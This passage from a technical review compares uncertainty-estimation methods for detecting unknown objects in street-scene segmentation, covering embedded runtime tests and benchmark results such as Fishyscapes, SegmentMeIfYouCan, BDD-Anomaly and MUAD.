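Even a single pass through a large segmentation network can be far too slow. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) compared its detector of unknown objects with PEBAL and RPL, two segmentation methods trained with COCO images as proxy unknowns. Neither PEBAL nor RPL needs an ensemble or repeated sampling, yet PEBAL ran at 2.80 frames a second (357 milliseconds per frame) and RPL at 3.26 (307 milliseconds). UNCOVER ran at 26.29 frames a second (38 milliseconds).

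UNCOVER is faster because it draws boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel. It adapts YOLOX, a fast object detector, by adding a class for unknown objects and an output that estimates how much of each box contains objects of any kind. Schmarje and colleagues call the result real-time, though it runs at slightly under 30 frames a second. A car that needs pixel labels to find the edge of the road would also have to run a segmentation network.

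### An uncertainty layer on an embedded computer

Vehicles and robots often use embedded computers, which have less power and memory than the graphics cards above. Goan and Fookes (2023), in *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems*, tested a deterministic method on one such computer, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier. They knew of no earlier work on estimating epistemic uncertainty in real time on such devices.

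Their method keeps an existing segmentation network and treats only the weights of the last layer as uncertain:

1. Continue training for 5,000 steps and, after the first 1,000, record the last layer's weights every 50 steps. This gives 80 recordings.
2. Compute the variance $\tau_{s,k}^2$ of each weight over the recordings, and use the original weights as the means. This is a simplified form of SWAG.
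3. For a new image, run the network once up to the last layer to get the features $h_k$ at each location.
4. Compute the mean $\mu_s$ of each class score in the usual way, and its variance as

$$v_s=\sigma^2+\sum_k \tau_{s,k}^2\,h_k^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a constant for noise. The variance requires only a second, similar layer applied to the squared features, so the method needs no sampling. The formula has the same form as the one for dropout before the last layer, and feature collapse defeats it in the same way.

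Goan and Fookes then approximate the average class probabilities. If a score has a normal distribution, its exponential has a log-normal distribution with mean $\exp(\mu_s+v_s/2)$. They divide each of these means by their sum:

$$\bar p_s\approx\frac{\exp(\mu_s+v_s/2)}{\sum_c\exp(\mu_c+v_c/2)}$$

This approximation can raise confidence when uncertainty in the scores should lower it. Suppose two classes have mean scores of 2 and 1, and only the first score is uncertain, with a variance of 2. A softmax of the mean scores gives the first class a probability of 0.73. Averaging the softmax over the uncertain score would lower this to about 0.68, but the approximation raises it to 0.88. Goan and Fookes measure epistemic uncertainty from the variances, so the problem mainly affects the class probabilities and their entropy, which they use to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

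The networks were converted to 16-bit precision with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast prediction, and timed over 1,000 passes. The table shows the 2023 results for Cityscapes, with frame rates converted to milliseconds per frame.

| Network | Plain, ms | With uncertainty, ms | Plain mIoU, % | mIoU with uncertainty, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet | 11.9 | 14.4 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| PPLiteSegT | 13.8 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
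| BiSeNetV1 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| PPLiteSegB | 17.6 | 19.2 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| ENet | 22.1 | 32.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

All five networks stayed within 33.3 milliseconds per frame with the uncertainty layer, though ENet left almost no time for anything else. The table omits a sixth network, BiSeNetV2, because its reported frame rate with uncertainty is higher than its rate without uncertainty and identical to BiSeNetV1's to three decimal places. One of the two identical figures is probably a copying error.

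The extra time varied widely between networks and datasets. For BiSeNetV1, it was 2.4 milliseconds on ADE20k (indoor and outdoor scenes) and 9.3 milliseconds on COCO-Stuff (everyday photographs). On CamVid, ENet's mIoU fell 2.5 points, from 59.5% to 57.0%, while PIDNet's fell only 0.3 points. Goan and Fookes don't give the image size with their frame rates, so images from a higher-resolution camera might take longer to process.

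Goan and Fookes's tests also show why developers should measure speed on the device they plan to use. ENet and BiSeNetV2 are fast on ordinary graphics cards but were slower than expected on the Jetson. They attribute this to operations that TensorRT handles less efficiently, such as ENet's many enlargement steps. They had added some of these steps themselves because TensorRT did not support ENet's original way of enlarging feature maps.

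These results are direct evidence that some uncertainty methods are fast enough, but they don't establish that the estimates are useful. Goan and Fookes judged the uncertainty only by looking at example images, where epistemic uncertainty was highest inside objects and aleatoric uncertainty was highest along their edges. They did not measure how well either type of uncertainty can be used to detect errors or unknown objects.

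A small ensemble might also run fast enough on the same computer. Two PIDNets run one after another would take about 24 milliseconds, leaving 9 for combining their predictions and for all other tasks. Three would take about 36 milliseconds and exceed the limit. Under the variance rule for ensembles, two members give a little over half the improvement of ten.

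## Detection of unknown objects: what direct comparisons show

Some uncertainty methods now run within a frame interval, so whether every family is either inaccurate or slow depends on how accurate those methods are. Researchers measure their accuracy on images of objects that the network never learned, and how they obtain these objects affects which methods do well.

### Where the unknown objects come from

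In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) used both pasted and real objects. For the Static set, they pasted objects from 12 Pascal VOC classes, such as cows, sofas and boats, into Cityscapes images and adjusted the objects to match the look of the photographs. They also added synthetic fog to some scenes so that a method could not find the objects by comparing each image with the original.

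The Web set works the same way, but its objects come from recent internet images and change every three months. The Lost & Found set consists of real photographs of small obstacles, taken with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues removed scenes whose obstacles were children or bicycles, because Cityscapes includes both. They keep most of the test images hidden because developers who knew which objects would appear could train a classifier to recognise them, and it would score well without estimating uncertainty.

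BDD-Anomaly leaves motorcycles and trains out of training. The version that Besnier and Franchi both use has 6,688 training images and 361 test images. Motorcycles and trains look somewhat like bicycles and buses, which are among the 17 training classes, so a network may confidently label a motorcycle as a bicycle or a train as a bus.

MUAD is computer-generated, so its unknown objects are part of the rendered scene. They include trains, bicycles, food stands and animals. Two further test sets combine unknown objects with mild or severe weather.

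In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) criticise the lack of variety in earlier test sets. They counted only seven kinds of object in the public part of Fishyscapes Lost & Found and three in a larger version of BDD-Anomaly, where they also found labelling mistakes. Their benchmark has two test sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with animals, unusual vehicles and other objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. RoadObstacle21 shows stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other obstacles on roads in Switzerland and Germany, sometimes at night or in snow, and its evaluation covers only pixels within the road area. At least three people checked each of the annotations, which are private.

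| Test set | Source of unknown objects | Kinds | Images | Unknown share of scored pixels, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into photographs | 12 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Real obstacles | 7 in the public part | 275 | 0.3 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Real, left out of training | 2 | 361 | about 1 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Real, from the web | 26 | 100 | 14.4 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Real, mostly placed on roads | 31 | 327 | 0.3 |

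The last column is also the AUPR that guessing would earn. For BDD-Anomaly it comes from the larger version, which has 810 test images.

### Small differences on BDD-Anomaly, larger ones on MUAD

Franchi and colleagues tested all three families on BDD-Anomaly in 2022, using PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. They also tested TRADI, which samples networks from weight distributions estimated during training, and ConfidNet, a network that predicts errors. All figures are percentages.

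| Method | mIoU | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.8 | 86.0 | 5.4 | 27.7 |
| Dropout | 49.5 | 85.2 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| ConfidNet | 52.8 | 85.4 | 5.1 | 29.1 |
| TRADI | 52.1 | 86.1 | 5.6 | 26.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.6 | 87.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 |
| LDU | 55.1 | 87.1 | 5.8 | 26.2 |

On this dataset, the ensemble had the best AUPR and FPR95, but its lead was small. If 1% of pixels are unknown, a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 26 known pixels for every unknown one with the ensemble, 27 with LDU and 29 with softmax. A planning system could hardly act on any of these maps without further filtering. LDU achieved about 56% of the ensemble's reduction in FPR95 and two thirds of its gain in AUPR, in a single pass.

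Improving the anomaly score may help detection more than improving the network. In the 2019 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, switching to the maximum logit as the score cut FPR95 on BDD-Anomaly by more than ten points. However, their larger backbone and per-image averaging prevent a direct comparison.

Franchi and colleagues found larger differences on MUAD, where they used DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50.

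| Method | AUPR, clear, % | FPR95, clear, % | AUPR, mild weather, % | FPR95, mild weather, % | AUPR, severe weather, % | FPR95, severe weather, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 26.0 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 67.5 | 10.7 | 75.5 |
| Dropout | 22.3 | 45.8 | 15.5 | 58.1 | 11.9 | 67.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 28.0 | 37.6 | 12.1 | 64.3 | 11.6 | 72.1 |
| LDU | 44.2 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 53.8 | 21.9 | 64.1 |

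LDU did best in every column, and its AUPR in clear conditions was 16 points above the ensemble's. This is the clearest published case of a single-pass method trained without proxies beating an ensemble at finding unknown objects in street scenes. But LDU's inventors reported the result themselves, the images were synthetic, and LDU did not have the same advantage on the real photographs of BDD-Anomaly. The two tests also used different networks, so the type of image may not be the only reason for the difference.

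Dropout was worse than softmax at detecting unknown objects in clear conditions, but better than both softmax and the ensemble in bad weather. Its calibration may explain this. In mild weather, dropout had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.308 for softmax and 0.245 for the ensemble, so it was probably less confident on familiar pixels that it had mislabelled. In severe weather, every method had an FPR95 above 64%.

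### What improved pasting revealed

In 2019, Blum and colleagues compared dropout with several single-pass methods, all based on DeepLabv3+, but did not test a deep ensemble. Their own method learns the density of the backbone's features with a normalising flow, a network that can represent more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. The version below flags a pixel only if its features are unlikely at every layer tested. The Dirichlet network and the void classifier were both trained with unlabelled Cityscapes objects as stand-ins for unknown ones. AP is average precision (AUPR), and all figures are percentages.

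| Method | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Web AP, March 2019 | Web AP, June 2019 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 80.3 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
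| Learned feature density | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 80.3 |

Between March and June, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended pasted objects into the Web images, for example by adding motion blur and matching the colours more closely. The density method's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while dropout's rose slightly. The objects also changed, but much of the density method's March score probably came from traces of the pasting. On the real obstacles of Lost & Found, the density method was only slightly better than softmax entropy.

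Dropout beat softmax on all these sets, unlike on BDD-Anomaly, but it lowered mIoU by 6.5 points. The Dirichlet network had by far the highest AP on Lost & Found but a worse FPR95 than softmax. It therefore ranked some unknown pixels very high and missed others almost completely. On that set, a developer would prefer the void classifier if they had to catch nearly every obstacle, and the Dirichlet network if they wanted few false alarms.

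### SegmentMeIfYouCan and its weak ensemble

The first SegmentMeIfYouCan results, from 2021, include methods from all three families and some outside them. Image resynthesis and SynBoost use a generative network to rebuild the image, then flag places where the two versions differ. "Entropy with proxies" is the network described earlier that was trained to give high entropy on COCO objects. The Lost & Found column refers to the original dataset without children and bicycles, and all figures are percentages.

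| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Lost & Found AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 55.0 |
| Learned feature density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 61.7 |
| Dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 36.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 |
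| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 57.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Entropy with proxies | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 77.9 |

The ensemble scored well below plain softmax on all three sets. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its AUPR was 0.3%, no better than guessing. This contradicts the results on BDD-Anomaly and MUAD, where ensembles beat softmax. A score that close to guessing probably reflects a problem with this ensemble, such as weak members or an unsuitable uncertainty score, and is poor evidence about ensembles in general. Methods on the benchmark can also use different segmentation networks, so its results do not isolate the effect of the uncertainty method.

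The best method on the two new test sets is deterministic and makes a single pass. It would contradict the 2022 claim if it counted as a fair example, but its advantage comes from training on proxies from COCO, whose many animals and teddy bears resemble some of the test objects. SynBoost also used extra data of this kind. Among the methods that did not, image resynthesis had the highest AUPR on RoadAnomaly21, but it needs a generative network as well as the segmentation network.

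Later segmentation networks have narrowed this gap. In 2022, RbA, the score for pixels not assigned to any region, reached an AP of 78.5% without proxies on Road Anomaly, the older dataset that RoadAnomaly21 extends. It used a large Swin-B backbone. The SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard accepts new entries, so its 2021 ranking shows only the state of the field when the benchmark began.

Chan and colleagues also count whole objects, because a few large objects can dominate a pixel-level score. Under one of their rules, a method finds an object if the adjusted IoU between the flagged region and the object is above 0.5. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if at most half of it lies on unknown objects. They applied this rule to the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21.

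| Method | Obstacles missed, % | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84 | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 97 | 8.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 94 | 11.5 |
| Learned feature density | 63 | 33.8 |
| SynBoost | 48 | 1.1 |
| Entropy with proxies | 46 | 0.5 |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the obstacles by this standard, despite an FPR95 of only 0.8%. This is partly because an obstacle counts as detected only if the method outlines it well. A warning that covers a third of a tree stump would help a car, but the stump still counts as missed. Small obstacles are another reason, because they have little effect on the pixel scores but count as much as large ones by this standard.

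### The evidence for "accurate or fast but not both"

Besnier and colleagues based this phrase on their reading of the literature and illustrated it by comparing ObsNet with ten other methods. All the methods used Bayesian SegNet for segmentation. The table gives FPR95 in percent. Besnier and colleagues counted ordinary segmentation errors as well as unknown objects, so these values are not comparable with those of Franchi and colleagues.

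| Method | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.0 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| Void classifier | 66.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Test-time augmentation, 25 passes | 66.5 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 63.8 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| ODIN | 60.0 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| ConfidNet | 60.9 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| Random changes to the weights | 59.2 | 48.7 | 61.3 |
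| Deep ensemble, 3 networks | 56.2 | 51.7 | 60.3 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 49.3 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet | 44.6 | 44.7 | 60.3 |

ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image, computed from the network's gradients, so it takes more than one pass.

The first two columns largely support the claim. Every method with an FPR95 below 60% on either dataset needs several passes, except ObsNet, which needs the equivalent of two. The results in these columns come from images with pasted animals and from a driving simulator. On the real photographs of BDD Anomaly, nine of the eleven methods lie between 60.3% and 63.5%, and 50 dropout passes improved on one softmax pass by only 2.4 points. ObsNet equalled the ensemble there. The real images therefore provide no example of a slow but accurate method.

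The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure used. The study's overview classes ConfidNet, which adds only a small network, as fast but inaccurate. On StreetHazards, however, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the ensemble (90.3% versus 88.9%), although its FPR95 was worse.

The methods also used different amounts of computation, with 50 passes for dropout and three networks for the ensemble. By the variance rule for ensembles, three networks give about 74% of the improvement from ten. If the same rule roughly holds for FPR95 on CamVid OOD, using ten networks would lower the ensemble's rate to about 53%, still above dropout's 49.3%. Dropout may also have had an advantage because Bayesian SegNet was designed for it. ObsNet's inventors chose the network and trained all the baselines themselves.

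### Sampling against one plain pass in a newer network

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compares sampling with a single pass through Mask2Former, a network that segments an image by proposing regions. Smith and Ferrie used three backbones: ResNet-50, Swin-B and DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large, varied image collection. They trained on Cityscapes and VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes, then tested each network on both datasets. The study covers semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two cars side by side.

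The samples came from three sources:

- Dropout at a rate of 10% in part of the head, with three, five or ten passes.
- Up to five earlier video frames, shifted into place using optical flow.
- Test-time augmentation with a mirrored image, two changes of scale, or both.

Combining sources multiplies the number of samples, so running three dropout passes on both an image and its mirror image gives six samples. The study tested 38 such configurations, each with two to 20 samples. It also tested a single plain pass.

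Averaging the samples is harder for Mask2Former than for a network that classifies each pixel, because each pass produces a list of regions, and the fourth region in one pass may correspond to the 21st in another. Smith and Ferrie match each region to the one with the most similar mask, ignoring its class, and compare later samples with a running average. Their method gave better results than two alternatives, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of samples. It could still pair unrelated regions when an unknown object appears as a region in only one pass.

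Smith and Ferrie then applied the uncertainty estimates to three tasks. OOD detection required distinguishing Cityscapes images with an added unknown object from images without one, and failure detection required identifying badly segmented images. The third task was calibration at each pixel. They report most results relative to the best score that one plain pass could achieve with the same weights.

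Sampling often improved OOD detection by more than 10%. It also improved calibration in semantic segmentation, where combining different kinds of sampling worked best. On most other tasks, a combination scored roughly the average of its parts. In panoptic failure detection, several kinds of sampling did worse than a single pass without sampling. Panoptic calibration varied most, with one outlier 100% worse than the single pass. No pairing of dataset and backbone gave a reliable improvement on every task.

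Detection of unknown objects seemed especially good with earlier frames, and Smith and Ferrie attribute much of this to the design of the test. They added the object only to the current frame, so it was missing from every earlier one and the samples disagreed. The method might detect an object that appears suddenly, such as a falling load, but this result is weak evidence that it would detect a mattress that has been in view for two seconds. Adding more earlier frames made detection worse, partly because alignment errors accumulated.

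These results do not show whether ensembles are more accurate than single-pass methods. Smith and Ferrie call all their sampling methods ensembles, but every sample comes from one set of trained weights, and the study includes no deep ensemble. Its plain pass also covers only the simplest deterministic scores, such as softmax probability and entropy, and not feature densities or LDU.

The study's choice of uncertainty scores may also favour sampling. For OOD and failure detection, it reports the best result over all available scores. One plain pass yields six scores and sampling yields 11, because scores such as mutual information need several predictions. The best of 11 would tend to exceed the best of six even if the additional scores were no better on average. A developer has to choose a score before seeing the unknown objects, so the gain from sampling would probably be smaller on the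 road.

The DINOv2 results are a weak test of what large pretrained models can do. On Cityscapes, the DINOv2 backbone reached an mIoU of 75.2%, compared with 77.4% for the much older ResNet-50. On ADE20K, a smaller DINOv2 beat the ResNet-50 by 50.1% to 45.8%. Smith and Ferrie attribute DINOv2's weaker result on Cityscapes to the lack of variety in the driving datasets. They also note that models based on DINOv2 did very well in the BRAVO challenge, a competition on reliable street-scene segmentation.

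In the 2024 VALUES study, Kahl and colleagues compared deep ensembles of five members with a plain softmax network, dropout, test-time augmentation and other methods on five tasks: detecting unfamiliar images, detecting failures, calibration, choosing images for annotation, and representing disagreement between human annotators. Ensembles were the most robust across tasks and datasets, and test-time augmentation was often an alternative that needed less computation. Smith and Ferrie agree about augmentation. But the unfamiliar images in VALUES contain no objects of new classes, so this result is little evidence about unknown objects.

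### Why the rankings change

The four benchmarks differ in how much the background resembles the training images. Learned feature density had an AUPR of 61.7% on Lost & Found but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, although both show small obstacles on roads. Lost & Found uses the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, while RoadObstacle21 includes snow, darkness and unfamiliar road surfaces. The density score is sensitive to all of these, so it raised 34 false alarms per image. Methods trained to recognise road more generally can ignore such changes.

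Even results on the same dataset can come from different tests. Published FPR95 values for the softmax output of a single network on BDD-Anomaly include 24.5% (Hendrycks and colleagues), 27.7% (Franchi and colleagues), 63.5% (Besnier and colleagues) and 20.6% (Galesso and colleagues, using entropy). The studies used different segmentation networks, and Besnier and colleagues also counted ordinary errors as positives. These values span 42.9 points, whereas softmax and an ensemble differ by 2.7 points in the study by Franchi and colleagues. A method can appear to beat one from another paper only because its test was easier.

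The backbone can affect detection more than the uncertainty method does, because a better backbone makes fewer mistakes on familiar pixels and provides more informative features. RbA, for example, lost about half its AP on Road Anomaly when a ResNet-101 replaced Swin-B. A comparison is fair only if all the methods use the same backbone, and even then its result may not hold for the small networks that many vehicles need.

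The choice of uncertainty score can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In U-SEG, mutual information was clearly the best score for recognising images with unknown objects, while predictive entropy was best for panoptic failure detection. As described earlier, Xia and Bouganis found mutual information to be the weaker score for detecting unfamiliar images in classification.

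Scores for whole images can also miss an unknown object. Suppose an image has two million pixels with an average entropy of 0.05 nats, mostly from outlines, which gives a total of 100,000. An unknown object of 10,000 pixels with an entropy of 1 nat per pixel adds just under 10%. If the total varies by 30% between quiet and crowded streets, it will often be higher for a crowded street without the object than for a quiet street with it. Yet the object could be easy to find at the pixel level, where its entropy is 20 times the average. Kahl and colleagues show that the method of combining pixel scores is crucial, and criticise studies that simply use the sum or the mean. A good image-level result, like those in U-SEG, also does not establish that the high uncertainty is on the object.

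The risk–coverage measure that U-SEG uses for failure detection penalises poor segmentation as well as poor uncertainty estimates. If averaging samples blurs the border between two parked cars, the panoptic result gets worse, and better uncertainty estimates may not make up for it. The same blurring does much less harm in semantic segmentation, which gives both cars the same label.
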